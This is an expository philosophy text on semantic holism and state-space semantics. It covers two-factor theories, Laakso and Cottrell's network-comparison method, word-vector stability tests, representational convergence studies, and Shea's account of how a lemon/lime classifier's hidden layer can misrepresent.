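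Pelletier accepts that some definitions make the two compatible, but he counts this against those definitions because he wants to capture what the two sides disagree about. He takes the disagreement to be over whether the meanings of words explain the meanings of sentences or the reverse. Fodor and Lepore point out in their reply to Brandom that an interpreter may have to start with whole sentences, but the meanings of those sentences could still depend on the meanings of their words. Likewise, in the cow example, the interpreter used eleven sentences to find the extension of "cow", and that extension then contributed to the truth condition of every sentence containing the word.

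The objection about pet fish therefore does not affect a holist who thinks that beliefs fix only extensions. "Goldie is a pet fish" is true if and only if Goldie is both a pet and a fish, whatever anyone infers about her weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Jason Stanley's practical argument for keeping extensions and truth conditions. Semanticists who let "dog" contribute something like the set of dogs have got much further in explaining how sentences work than those who let it contribute a set of inferences. This doesn't show that inferential semantics is impossible, and *Semantic Holism in Scientific Language* (2022) offers a formal model of holism in science that largely keeps compositionality.

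### Room for false beliefs

The third objection threatens truth most directly:

1. Every inference a person accepts is part of what her words mean.
2. If an inference is part of what her words mean, it is valid.
3. So every inference she accepts is valid.

The same argument applies to beliefs. If everything a person believes about gold is part of what she means by "gold", all of those beliefs seem to be true. The patient who thought he had arthritis in his thigh would be right, because by "arthritis" he would mean a disease that can affect thighs.

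The second premise is plausible for some words. The inference from "A and B" to "A" seems to be part of what "and" means, and it can't lead from a truth to a falsehood. A molecularist can accept the premise without much trouble, since on that view most of our beliefs are not part of any meaning and can still be false. A holist who accepts it must conclude that none of our beliefs are false. The cow example avoided this result because the speaker's belief about Dobbin helped to fix what "cow" applied to and was still false.

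The replies about context, communities and norms also help here, to different degrees. On Bilgrami's view, beliefs that don't matter in a conversation can be false, but the ones that do matter seem safe from error. Suppose two people believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and a quiz asks them for a product that comes from only one plant. "Sugar" would be the right answer for them, although much of the world's sugar comes from beet. If the community's inferences determine meaning, an individual can be wrong, but it is hard to see how the community could be. Brandom's appeal to the inferences people should make deals best with error, since there is no worry that those inferences are mistaken. But appealing to communities or norms won't help a holist like Block, who adopted the view to explain what goes on in individual minds.

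Block rejects the second premise. He thinks the holistic part of meaning is narrow content, and that narrow content is neither true nor false. His argument uses the two women, on Earth and on the planet with XYZ, who both accept "Water contains hydrogen". If the narrow content they share had a truth value, it would be the same for both, but one woman's belief is true and the other's is false. So an inference that helps make up narrow content doesn't have to be valid.

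He argues that this holds even for an inference as basic as the one from "water" to "liquid". He imagines another planet where "water" refers to H₂O, but water is rare and most of the things people call "liquids" are granular solids that only look like liquids. When people there say "Water is a liquid", they are wrong, although the same sentence is true on Earth.

This protects the holist from the conclusion that every belief is true, but it requires a major concession. Block would have to accept the conclusion that holism leaves nothing for the world to make true or false, at least for narrow content. He can still call the woman's belief true, but only because it also has wide content, which is not holistic. He has not shown that the same content can both depend on the whole system and be true or false.

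### Two kinds of content and the number four

Theories like Block's and Field's are called two-factor theories. They give narrow content the job of explaining how people think and act, and wide content the job of explaining reference and truth. The two can vary separately:

| Case | Narrow content | Wide content |
|---|---|---|
| The two women accept "Water contains hydrogen" | the same | different |
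| Ann accepts "Dogs are good pets" and Ben rejects it | different | the same |

The second row lets Ann and Ben disagree again, because their sentence has one truth condition and so only one of them can be right. Two-factor theorists can also define similarity without the earlier circularity, by counting Ann's and Ben's narrow contents for "dog" as similar if most of the inferences they draw with the word have the same wide contents.

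Block has another argument that narrow content is holistic, which he shares with Putnam. Two boys, alike in every internal respect, grow up in communities where "grug" refers to different drinks, beer in one and whisky in the other. At ten, neither knows enough about grug for the difference to have affected him, so the word's narrow content is the same for both. By twelve, one has learned that grug is beer and the other that it is whisky. The word's narrow content now seems to differ between them, so it must have changed for at least one. Since they have learned only the sort of thing teenagers ordinarily learn, we should expect narrow content to change whenever people learn something substantial.

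Fodor and Lepore object that identifying meaning with total inferential role would make psychological laws impossible. If no two people have quite the same belief that they are in danger, there can be no law about what that belief does to them. Block replies that laws can generalize over contents without mentioning particular ones. For example, anyone who has a goal and believes that some action is required to achieve it will try to perform that action. This can be true of everyone even if no two people have exactly the same goal. He compares "the belief that one is in immediate danger releases adrenaline" to "large slippery rocks on mountain-tops can damage cars on roads below", which may also be true but is not a law of physics.

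It is harder for a two-factor theorist to explain what ties a word's narrow meaning to its reference. Fodor and Lepore asked why a word couldn't have the narrow meaning of "water" but refer to the number four. A speaker with such a word would ask for "water" when thirsty and expect it to put out fires, but her sentence "Water is wet" would be true if and only if the number four were wet. This seems impossible, and a two-factor theorist should be able to say why.

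She could say that reference requires a causal connection, and that numbers don't cause anything. But then the causal connection alone determines the truth condition, and the inferential role only happens to accompany it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the worry is most serious for theories of this kind. It is less serious if narrow content helps determine reference, as Frege expected of the way we think of a thing.

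Chalmers's two-dimensional framework has this feature, and the encyclopedia says that present-day defenders of the two-factor approach are more likely to endorse something like it. He gives a word such as "water" a primary intension, roughly a rule for what the word refers to, depending on what the speaker's surroundings turn out to be like. The two women share this rule. If the clear, drinkable stuff in the lakes around a speaker is H₂O, "water" refers to H₂O, and if it is XYZ, "water" refers to XYZ. Under this rule, "water" would not refer to the number four in any ordinary surroundings.

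This also bears on Block's argument about truth values. "Today is Monday" has one standing meaning, but it is true on some days and false on others. Its meaning is still connected to truth, because we use it to work out what to check on any given day. Likewise, the women's shared rule has no truth value by itself, but combined with each woman's surroundings, it determines a truth condition.

However, Chalmers does not identify either kind of content with an inferential role. He allows that inferential roles, which could be holistic, may ground what some of our words mean. The holism would then apply to what fixes the rule, not to the rule itself, so we can't use his framework to defend the view that meaning *is* total inferential role.

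### Counting beliefs

Ludwig argues that content holism, the strict view on which each belief has its content partly because of every other, is not just implausible but contradictory. He asks what makes two beliefs two and not one. Someone can believe that an animal is in the garden without believing that a giraffe is, so these are different beliefs, even if nobody can believe the second without believing the first. The argument then runs as follows:

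1. Two of a person's beliefs are different if and only if it is possible to have at least one of them without the other.
2. If content holism is true, it is not possible to have any of a person's beliefs without all the others.
3. So if content holism is true, no person has more than one belief.
4. But content holism also requires every believer to have many beliefs.

A holist might reject the first premise on the grounds that a magnet's north and south poles can't exist apart, yet there are still two of them. Ludwig would presumably answer that we can tell the poles apart by where they are, whereas one person's beliefs differ only in content. He makes a similar point about the popular picture of beliefs as nodes in a network, which assumes that we can identify the nodes before we know their contents. We might try to identify them by their roles in a person's thinking, but an account that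 matched our ordinary distinctions between beliefs would have to count beliefs as we ordinarily do, which brings back the first premise. We might instead treat the nodes as different symbols, like different written words. Ludwig replies that shapes count as symbols only because someone treats them as symbols, so a difference in symbols can't be what makes two thoughts different.

Ludwig also considers a version of holism that treats beliefs as relations to propositions. The propositions are independent of one another, but they come in sets, and anyone who believes one member of a set must believe all the others and nothing else. He replies that this is holism about which contents a person can have together, not about the contents themselves. He also suspects that we can tell propositions apart only by asking whether someone could believe one without believing the other.

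Few if any philosophers have held the strict view, so the contradiction may not refute anyone. The contradiction does not arise for holism about what fixes meaning. When the speaker in the cow example gave up his belief that Daisy was a cow, he kept his other ten beliefs, and their truth conditions did not change. His belief about Daisy was therefore a separate belief by Ludwig's test, even though it had helped to fix what "cow" applied to.

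## Meaning as position in a neural activation space

Holists who require meanings to be similar rather than identical need a way to measure similarity, and Block conceded that nobody had said which dimensions to measure it along. The philosopher Paul Churchland thought the activation spaces of brains and artificial networks provided those dimensions. On his view, a concept is a region of such a space, and its content consists in how near it is to other regions. Fodor and Lepore called this state-space semantics and attacked it in their 1992 book on holism. The dispute lasted for years, and parts of it have returned in recent work on whether large neural networks all learn the same geometry.

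Churchland's simplified example is a three-dimensional space for faces. As Fodor and Lepore (1999) explain in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, each dimension stands for a property that affects how similar faces look, such as the width of the nose, and a point's position along that dimension gives the width that the system represents the face as having. Churchland thought a realistic space would need at least twenty dimensions. With the right ones, faces that people judge to look alike would lie close together.

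Networks can develop a space like this through training. In the 1980s, Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to pronounce English text. It had a hidden layer, a set of units between the input and the output. When they grouped the hidden layer's activation patterns by distance, the hard "c" sound ended up with "k", and the vowels and consonants formed two large groups.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list some psychological findings that Churchland's view would explain. People largely agree about which things are similar, and they recognize a word faster just after seeing a related one. They also treat some members of a category as more typical than others, which makes sense if the typical members lie near the middle of the category's region in activation space.

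The view is holistic because the content of each concept depends on its region's distances from all the other regions. If someone's region for wolves moves, its distance from the region for dogs changes, and so does part of the content of *dog*.

### What the dimensions stand for

Distances depend on which dimensions we choose. If we replaced nose width in the face space with the person's weight, nearness would no longer predict which faces look alike. Churchland therefore has to explain why some properties serve as dimensions and others do not. Fodor and Lepore point out that we could locate apples in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, or locate red in a space of fruits, because typical red is the red of apples. Older theories that defined words by lists of features had the same problem, because they had to explain why we should define "mother" in terms of "parent" and not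 the other way round.

Adding more dimensions doesn't help, because the theory explains concepts by their positions on the dimensions without explaining the dimensions themselves. If every concept had its own dimension, we could learn from the theory only that apples score highly on the apple dimension.

It is also unclear what gives the dimensions their content. Placing *apple* high on a redness dimension in effect counts the inference from "apple" to "red" as part of the concept. The redness dimension can't then get its content from its connection with apples, since that would be circular. If it gets its content from a position in some further space, the same question arises about that space's dimensions.

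According to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland came to rely on causes to explain what a dimension stands for. On this account, a dimension stands for redness because red things affect it. They did not object to this but asked why *dog* could not get its content from dogs in the same way. If it could, positions in the space would no longer be needed to explain content, and we would be back with Fodor's atomism.

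Different people's spaces may also have different dimensions. Suppose Ann thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and Ben has never heard of Guadalajara. Ann's concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that Ben's space lacks. We can measure distances within either space, but we can't use them to determine how similar Ann's concept is to Ben's. Even if their spaces had the same dimensions, Ann and Ben might weight them differently. Ann might care whether philosophers are well read but not whether engineers are, and Ben the reverse. Fodor and Lepore saw this as the instability objection to holism, restated in geometric terms.

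### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell replied that we don't need to match the dimensions. If content lies in distances, then points in two spaces represent the same thing just in case they stand in the same distance relations to the other points. Their method for comparing two networks has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same inputs and record the pattern of activity that each input produces.
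2. Within each network, measure the straight-line distance between every pair of patterns. With *m* inputs, there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means that the distances in one network rise in a straight line with those in the other, and a correlation near 0 means that there is no such relationship.

Suppose one network has two hidden units and another has three, and we give both of them inputs A, B and C.

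| Input | Pattern in network 1 | Pattern in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| B | (3, 0) | (1, 7, 1) |
| C | (0, 4) | (1, 1, 9) |

The distances are:

| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 6 |
| A and C | 4 | 8 |
| B and C | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | √(6² + 8²) = 10 |

The average distance is 4 in network 1 and 8 in network 2. The distances differ from these averages by −1, 0 and 1 in network 1, and by −2, 0 and 2 in network 2. Multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding the results gives 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. The squared differences add up to 2 in network 1 and 8 in network 2. We divide 4 by √(2 × 8), which is also 4, and get a correlation of 1.

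The coordinates are very different, but both networks arrange the inputs in a triangle of the same shape. Moving, rotating or reflecting a whole space doesn't change its distances, and differences in scale don't affect the correlation. The correlation does depend on which input is at which corner. If network 2 swapped its patterns for B and C, the triangle would be the same, but the correlation would fall to 0.5.

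However, two sets of distances can correlate perfectly even when the shapes differ, because adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change the correlation. Distances of 3, 4 and 5 form a right triangle. Adding 10 to each gives 13, 14 and 15, which correlate perfectly with the original distances but form a nearly equilateral triangle.

### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. For each sample they had readings of light at wavelengths across the visible spectrum. In the first experiment they used four encodings of the samples, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species:

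- The real encoding gave the network 12 readings as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The binary encoding turned the same readings into 96 zeros and ones.
- The Gaussian encoding turned each reading into a bump of activity spread over five units.
- The sequential encoding gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit.

The list was ordered by colour, starting with 115 reds and 120 yellows, so even a sample's number carried some information about its colour.

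They trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units but different random starting connections. Every correlation was above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 between networks with the real, binary and Gaussian encodings. Correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower. The agreement between the real and Gaussian networks is not very surprising, since those two encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training. The binary encoding had a correlation of only about 0.6 with either of them, so training did bring its networks closer to theirs.

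In the second experiment they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and used only the real and sequential encodings, with slight changes. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these results:

| What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Real-encoding networks of different sizes | 0.934 on average |
| Sequential-encoding networks of different sizes | 0.934 on average |
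| Real-encoding networks and their own inputs | 0.232 on average |
| Sequential-encoding networks and their own inputs | 0.333 on average |
| Real-encoding networks and sequential-encoding networks | about 0.3 |

The number of hidden units made little difference, and the low correlations with the inputs show that the networks had not simply copied their geometry. These results are good evidence against the claim that we cannot compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

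The low correlation in the last row is less encouraging. Laakso and Cottrell thought it was low because they had trained these networks for less time. But if content lies in distances, "red" had quite different contents in the two groups of networks, even though both had learned to sort samples into the same five colours.

### Whether similar activity means similar content

Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland, who had adopted this method, was answering the wrong question. He needed to compare semantic spaces, whose dimensions are properties such as redness, but Laakso and Cottrell had compared neural spaces, whose dimensions are neurons or units. Explaining how brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states, they argued, is like explaining how jets and diesels can both be engines. It is a reasonable question, but not especially one about meaning. Churchland also needed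 an argument that similar neural states have similar contents, and Fodor and Lepore could not find one.

They added that two people's concepts can differ even when one person's semantic space contains the other's. Suppose Ben's space has only three dimensions, for hardness, colour and weight, and Ann's has these and a fourth for how animate things are. Both put rocks in the same place on the three dimensions they share, but Ann thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. It would be odd to say that Ann and Ben have similar concepts of a rock.

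Laakso and Cottrell's method could detect this difference, because Ann's extra dimension changes the distances between her representations of rocks and of everything else. But the method can't show that distance is the right thing to measure. Laakso and Cottrell take that assumption from Churchland, and they show that if he is right about content, we can compare contents across networks.

The triangles give some reason to doubt that distances are enough to determine content. Suppose A, B and C are a dog, a wolf and a teapot for network 1, but three musical chords for network 2. The correlation is still 1, yet nobody would conclude that one of the chord patterns means *dog*. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such results by labelling each point with the input that produced it and comparing points with the same label. But these labels record causal connections between the patterns and things outside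 the network, and Fodor's atomism relies on those connections.

Distances can also fail to distinguish contents within one network. In the small code for *dog*, *teapot*, *rain* and *ladder*, each pattern is about 0.99 from each of the other three. If a pattern's content depended only on its distances to other patterns, all four would have the same content. Larger spaces are unlikely to be so symmetrical, and their irregularities might in principle let us match two spaces without shared inputs.

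Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity of content could replace sameness of content in explanations of behaviour or in an account of truth conditions. If a woman wants a diamond and believes that a certain stone is one, that explains why she buys it, but if she believes only that the stone is similar to a diamond, as an imitation would be, she may well not buy it. A landscape with a tiger in it can be very similar to one without a tiger, but an animal needs to respond to them differently.

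### Learning more about the same thing

People with different histories pick up different information about the same things, and a theory of content has to specify which of these differences are differences in meaning. Fodor and Lepore called this the collateral information problem. Calvo Garzón (2003) argues in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations cannot help Churchland's supporters solve it.

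One reason to agree is that the networks in the colour experiments did not have different histories in the relevant sense. They all learned from the same samples, with the same five labels, so none could learn anything about red things that the others could not.

We can adapt the first triangle to see what might happen if one had. Let A, B and C be dogs, wolves and cats, and suppose Ann and Ben both have patterns for them at (0, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). The distances AB, AC and BC are then 3, 4 and 5 for both people. A dog bites Ann, and her pattern for dogs moves to (0, 0, 4), along a dimension that responds to danger. Her distances are now 5, 5.7 and 5, and their correlation with Ben's falls from 1 to 0. Most people would say that Ann has learned something about dogs but still means the same thing by "dog".

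With more inputs the effect would be smaller. If one pattern out of 627 moves, only 626 of the 196,251 distances change, and the correlation would probably stay close to 1. So we can learn little about any particular concept from a high correlation. Ann and Ben could have very different concepts of dogs, and the overall correlation could still be high. We could correlate only the distances that involve dogs, but then the bite would have a large effect again.

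Davidson's interpreter used the principle of charity to separate what people mean from what they believe. Laakso and Cottrell's method has no equivalent. A holist who agrees with Quine about analyticity may not object to this, but she then has to accept that the correlation measures similarity of meaning and belief together.

### Word vectors and a Gertrude Stein novel

Grindrod and colleagues answer some of these objections for language models that represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers used as coordinates. The dimensions of such a model are not semantic properties. In the toy table for "dog" and "cat", they were word counts. In Word2vec, a neural network that learns by predicting words from their neighbours or the reverse, they generally have no interpretation we could state. So these theorists don't have to explain why redness is a dimension and *dog* is not.

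The number of dimensions to use is then a practical question. A circle fits in two dimensions, so a third adds nothing. Similarly, engineers can test whether a model performs better with more dimensions.

Grindrod and colleagues distinguish a word's absolute position, which is its coordinates, from its differential position, which is how near it is to other words. Rotating the whole space changes almost all the coordinates but none of the distances. Retraining a model like Word2vec also changes the coordinates, because training starts from random values. Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, takes this to show that a vector has no meaning apart from its position among the others. If so, only changes in differential position matter to the instability objection.

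We can detect these changes by listing a word's nearest neighbours, which works in any number of dimensions. Hamilton and colleagues used such lists to check whether their models of texts from different periods had captured known changes in meaning, such as the shift of "awful" from "awe-inspiring" to "terrible".

To test how stable the lists are, Grindrod and colleagues built a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but uses only 5,317 different words. For each word, they counted the words within ten places on either side. They then added Ernest Hemingway's just under 1,500-word story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place" and repeated the calculations. They measured nearness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

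| | "know" | "glass" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in the novel | 1,405 | 2 |
| Uses in the story | 3 | 5 |
| Nearest words before adding the story | understand, it, see, think | chandeliers, prisms, brocade, couches |
| Nearest words after adding the story | understand, it, see, think | saucer, waiter, table, leaves |

All the similarity scores that Grindrod and colleagues list for "know" changed, but only slightly. Its similarity to "understand", for instance, went from 0.95231 to 0.95284. Its nine nearest neighbours stayed the same and in the same order, but all nine nearest neighbours of "glass" were replaced. The story is set in a café, where a glass is something to drink from, and Grindrod and colleagues think it fair to say that "glass" means something different in the enlarged model.

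For their larger test, they trained one Word2vec model on 372,194 Wikipedia articles (about 143 million words) and another on the same articles plus the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (about 21 million words). The word "can" kept the same ten nearest neighbours, with only the last two changing places. "Atomism" occurred 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia, but seven of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. In the second model, "common-sense", "stoics" and "metaphysics" replaced "structuralist", "hegelian" and "dialectics". Some of these changes may be due to chance, since two runs of Word2vec on the same text would also differ.

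Grindrod and colleagues conclude that word meanings in these models are stable enough for communication, and that the remaining instability is useful because it lets us detect subtle changes in meaning. They suggest that successful communication may be a matter of degree. For example, if a guest says he likes peas and his host cooks marrowfat peas, the guest discovers that they understood the word slightly differently.

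The tests show that a holistic model can take in new text without every word's neighbours changing. However, Wikipedia makes up about 87% of the text behind the second Word2vec model, and the Stein novel makes up more than 99% of the text in the enlarged simple model. The tests are therefore closer to comparing one speaker before and after some further reading than to comparing two speakers with different lives.

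They also do not solve the problem of collateral information. Someone who reads a story set in a café may learn more about cafés without any change in what "café" means to them. Musil remarks that if a model learned from texts full of sentences like "Cats can fly", we could not expect its vector for "cats" to be any good. A word's neighbours depend on what people say about things, whether or not what they say is part of the word's meaning.

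### Whether separately trained networks converge

More recent studies compare networks that differ in both training data and design. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that increasingly capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. Images and sentences are like the shadows on the wall, and more capable networks are supposed to recover more of the world that casts them.

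"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures how closely two networks align by comparing neighbours. For each input, it finds the *k* inputs nearest to it in each network and calculates the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average of these fractions. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks were more aligned with one another than those that did badly were.

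Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and their captions to the language models. Better language models were more aligned with vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. If *k* is 10 and there are 1,024 pairs, random lists would score about 0.01. So 0.16 would be far above chance, but on average the lists would share fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

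They offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best ones, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about an idealized world, in which each event has exactly one image and one caption of its own. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur close together from things that don't. For two events *a* and *b*, the similarity between the vectors in such a network approaches the following quantity, give or take a constant:

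log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

This compares how often *a* and *b* occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For example, if umbrellas and puddles each appear 1% of the time and appear together 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 0.005/0.0001, or 50. In the idealized world the ratio is the same for images as for captions, so networks trained on either should learn the same geometry.

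Real captions leave out much of what is in a picture, and it is hard to see what picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues found that alignment improved with more detailed captions, as we would expect from the argument. They also found that colours have roughly the same arrangement in language models, in human perception and in a space based on which colours occur together in images.

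Several papers from 2026 question how strong this evidence is. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that a test with 1,024 pairs captures only coarse structure. When they added more data, alignment collapsed unless they increased *k* in proportion. In a set of a thousand pictures, a spaniel's nearest neighbours might be the same few dogs in two networks, but in a set of a million, which would contain many spaniels, its nearest neighbours might differ between the networks. They also found that, among recent language models, alignment no longer rises with the model's strength.

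*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Untrained models, whose parameters were random, were more similar to one another than trained models were. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design. Convergence was also strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

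Researchers also disagree about whether networks converge on a whole geometry or only on which items are near each other. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), corrected the similarity scores for chance. After the correction, the overlap between neighbours still grew with model size, but the growth in a more global measure, which compares all the similarities in two spaces at once, largely disappeared. They concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge.

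Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the adjustment itself may have removed the global trend, because it applies to the highest score among a network's layers. They regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) raises a different problem with such comparisons. The local measures compare relations such as which points are neighbours, whereas the global ones depend on the geometry, so a disagreement between them might be due to either the scale or the kind of structure they compare.

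This matters for state-space semantics because Laakso and Cottrell defined sameness of content by distances, and points in two networks can have the same neighbours at different distances. If the distances in the first triangle were 3, 40 and 41 instead of 3, 4 and 5, every point would keep the same nearest neighbour, but C would be about ten times as far from A. So even if Gröger and colleagues are right about neighbourhoods, Churchland would also need the distances to be similar, unless he was willing to say that content depends only on which regions are nearby.

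### What shared geometry shows about content

Even if two networks had the same geometry for a large set of shared inputs, they might not represent the same things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a criterion for what fixes content, we risk mistaking a correlation for a representation. Neuroscientists have a similar worry about representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced to compare brain activity with computer models when nobody knows which units correspond to which neurons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that the method can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how the systems work.

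For example, suppose every animal in a set of photographs is on grass and every tool is on a table. One network might respond to the animals and tools, and another to the grass and tables. Both would put the same photographs close together, and their distances could be very highly correlated, even though one network's patterns would be about animals and the other's about grass. A photograph of a dog on a table would help tell the two networks apart.

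Shared geometry is therefore better evidence of shared content when the inputs are more varied, because fewer alternative contents fit all of them. But some alternatives may remain however many inputs we add. For example, if every creature with a heart has kidneys and vice versa, we can't use photographs of real animals to tell whether a pattern represents having a heart or having kidneys.

Two holistic systems can be compared even if they have different dimensions, so Fodor and Lepore were wrong if they thought otherwise. If content lies in the relations among patterns of neural activity, two minds could have similar contents despite having different numbers of neurons. But these comparisons rely on shared inputs to match patterns across systems, so they do not show that the relations alone give the patterns their content.

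## Whether a distributed neural state can be true or false

Churchland's state-space semantics was meant to replace sameness of meaning with similarity of position in activation space. Fodor and Lepore doubted that a theory based on similarity could give truth conditions for even the simplest sentence, and used "Nixon is dead" as their test case.

An ordinary theory of meaning assigns the man Nixon to the name "Nixon" and the property of being dead to "is dead", so "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Fodor and Lepore guessed that a similarity theory would assign "is dead" a range of properties similar to being dead, such as being in a coma on one's deathbed. The sentence could then be true while Nixon was in a coma but still alive. Unlike predicates with the same meaning, predicates with similar meanings usually don't apply to all the same things.

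Defining rough truth by similarity doesn't work either. On such a definition, "Nixon is dead" is roughly true if and only if Nixon's state is similar to being dead. But dogs are similar to cats, and "dogs are cats" isn't even roughly true. Fodor and Lepore point out that things are always similar in some respect, as dogs and cats are in being common pets, whereas "roughly true" isn't relative to a respect.

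They also argued that similarity can't be carried over from words to sentences. "Cat" is similar to part of the meaning of "The leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence's meaning is similar to part of the meaning of "The explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But nothing in the explosion sentence is similar in meaning to "cat".

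These arguments work against a theory that replaces sameness of extension with similarity. But Fodor and Lepore say in a note that they know of no published theory that does this. The proposals they had seen either kept the ordinary notion of extension or didn't discuss it.

If the geometry of a space only helps to fix an extension, two doctors' regions for *dead* could differ in shape and in distance from their regions for *comatose*, and both could still have the dead as their extension. "Nixon is dead" would have the same truth condition for both doctors, and Nixon's being in a coma would not satisfy it, however close the two regions were. This is the same many-to-one pattern by which a speaker could change his beliefs about Daisy and still mean cow by "cow". The argument about Nixon does not refute a theory of this kind, but it shows that the theory needs a rule for getting from a region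 to a set of things, and that nearness alone is not such a rule.

### What a state needs to be true or false

A state can be true or false only if it meets three conditions:

- It is about something.
- It represents that thing as being a certain way.
- It can occur when the thing is not that way.

The concept *dog* fails the second condition, but the thought "That is a dog" meets all three.

We can't tell what a state is about from its causes alone. Eliasmith (2000) notes in *How Neurons Mean* that when a dog causes someone's "dog" state, so do the photons that hit her retina and the dog's ancestors. In *Neurosemantics and Categories*, Eliasmith (2005) attributes the failure of several theories to a confusion between a state's referent, which is the thing it is about, and its content, which is the properties it attributes to that thing. Suppose a cat sets off the "dog" state at dusk. If we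 keep the two apart, the referent is the cat, the content is being a dog, and the state is wrong because the cat isn't a dog.

### Lemons and limes

A small network shows how a region of activation space can meet these conditions. Suppose engineers put a camera over a conveyor belt and train a network with two hidden units to sort lemons from limes. After training, most lemons produce patterns near (0.8, 0.8) and most limes near (0.2, 0.2). We assign each pattern to the nearer of these two points, so the lemon region contains every pattern whose two numbers add up to more than 1.

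| Fruit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lemon | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | lemon |
| Greenish lemon | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | lemon |
| Ordinary lime | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | lime |
| Yellow lime | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | lemon |

Limes turn yellow if they ripen on the tree, and the last fruit is a yellow lime. If the extension of the lemon region is the set of lemons, the network has misrepresented a lime as a lemon. If the extension is whatever produces a pattern in the region, it includes the yellow lime, and the network has made no mistake. To allow for mistakes, we need a way to assign the region an extension that excludes some of the things that produce patterns in it.

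Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, proposes a rule for assigning content. He treats clusters, the groups of nearby points that form in the hidden layer during training, as the vehicles of content. A cluster's content is the property shared by the samples that produce patterns in it. That property must also distinguish them from the samples in other clusters and be relevant, causally or by definition, to the task. He identifies clusters from samples that the trained network classifies correctly, so a later mistake doesn't become part of the content. The lemon cluster can therefore represent being a lemon, and the yellow lime produces a false representation.

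Distances between points help determine which patterns belong to the same vehicle, but the vehicle does not represent those distances. If the engineers trained the network further on yellow limes, the limes might come to produce patterns near (0.4, 0.3), in the lime region. Many distances in the space would change and the network would make fewer mistakes, but the lemon region would still have lemons as its extension. Content is fixed partly holistically, since a cluster's content has to differ from that of its neighbours, but the lemon cluster's content concerns only lemons.

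Shea's rule does not always give a single answer. If all the lemons in the training set were yellow and all the limes green, the cluster might represent being yellow, which helps tell lemons from limes. Its representation of the last fruit would then be true, and the error would come later, when the network's output classifies the fruit as a lemon. Shea allows for this because he thinks hidden layers often represent intermediate features.

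He also describes a network that researchers trained to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. It did badly on a new set of photographs. In the original set, all the pictures with tanks were taken in the morning and all those without tanks in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the light. The researchers apparently never published this result. If the story is accurate, the network's outputs were false as claims about tanks, but its hidden layer may have represented the light correctly.

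The outputs can be false only if they were about tanks, and they were about tanks because the researchers intended them to be. Shea accepts that the contents in his examples derive from the aims of the people who train the network. He suggests that in an animal, evolution or learning from rewards might replace those aims. He makes a related point about Fodor's theory, on which horses cause thoughts of cows only because cows do. In our network, yellow limes activate the lemon output only because lemons do, but that dependence exists because someone trained the network to detect lemons, so the training, rather than the dependence, explains why the output means *lemon*.

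### A predicate without a subject term

In the sentence "That is a lemon", "that" picks out the fruit and "is a lemon" describes it. The network has nothing that corresponds to "that". Its lemon region serves as the predicate, and the fruit is the subject simply because it is under the camera. Shea calls this "feature-placing". He still regards the content as a complete proposition, roughly that the sample now present has a certain property, although the vehicle has no separate parts for the sample and the property.

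When the belt is empty, both units might be near 0, and the pattern would fall in the lime region. If the pattern's content is "There is a lime here", it is false. If the content is "That is a lime", "that" refers to nothing, and many philosophers would say that the pattern is neither true nor false. Nothing about the network favours one reading over the other. The engineers could add a third output for an empty belt, which would give them a reason to read the other two as claims about whatever fruit is present.

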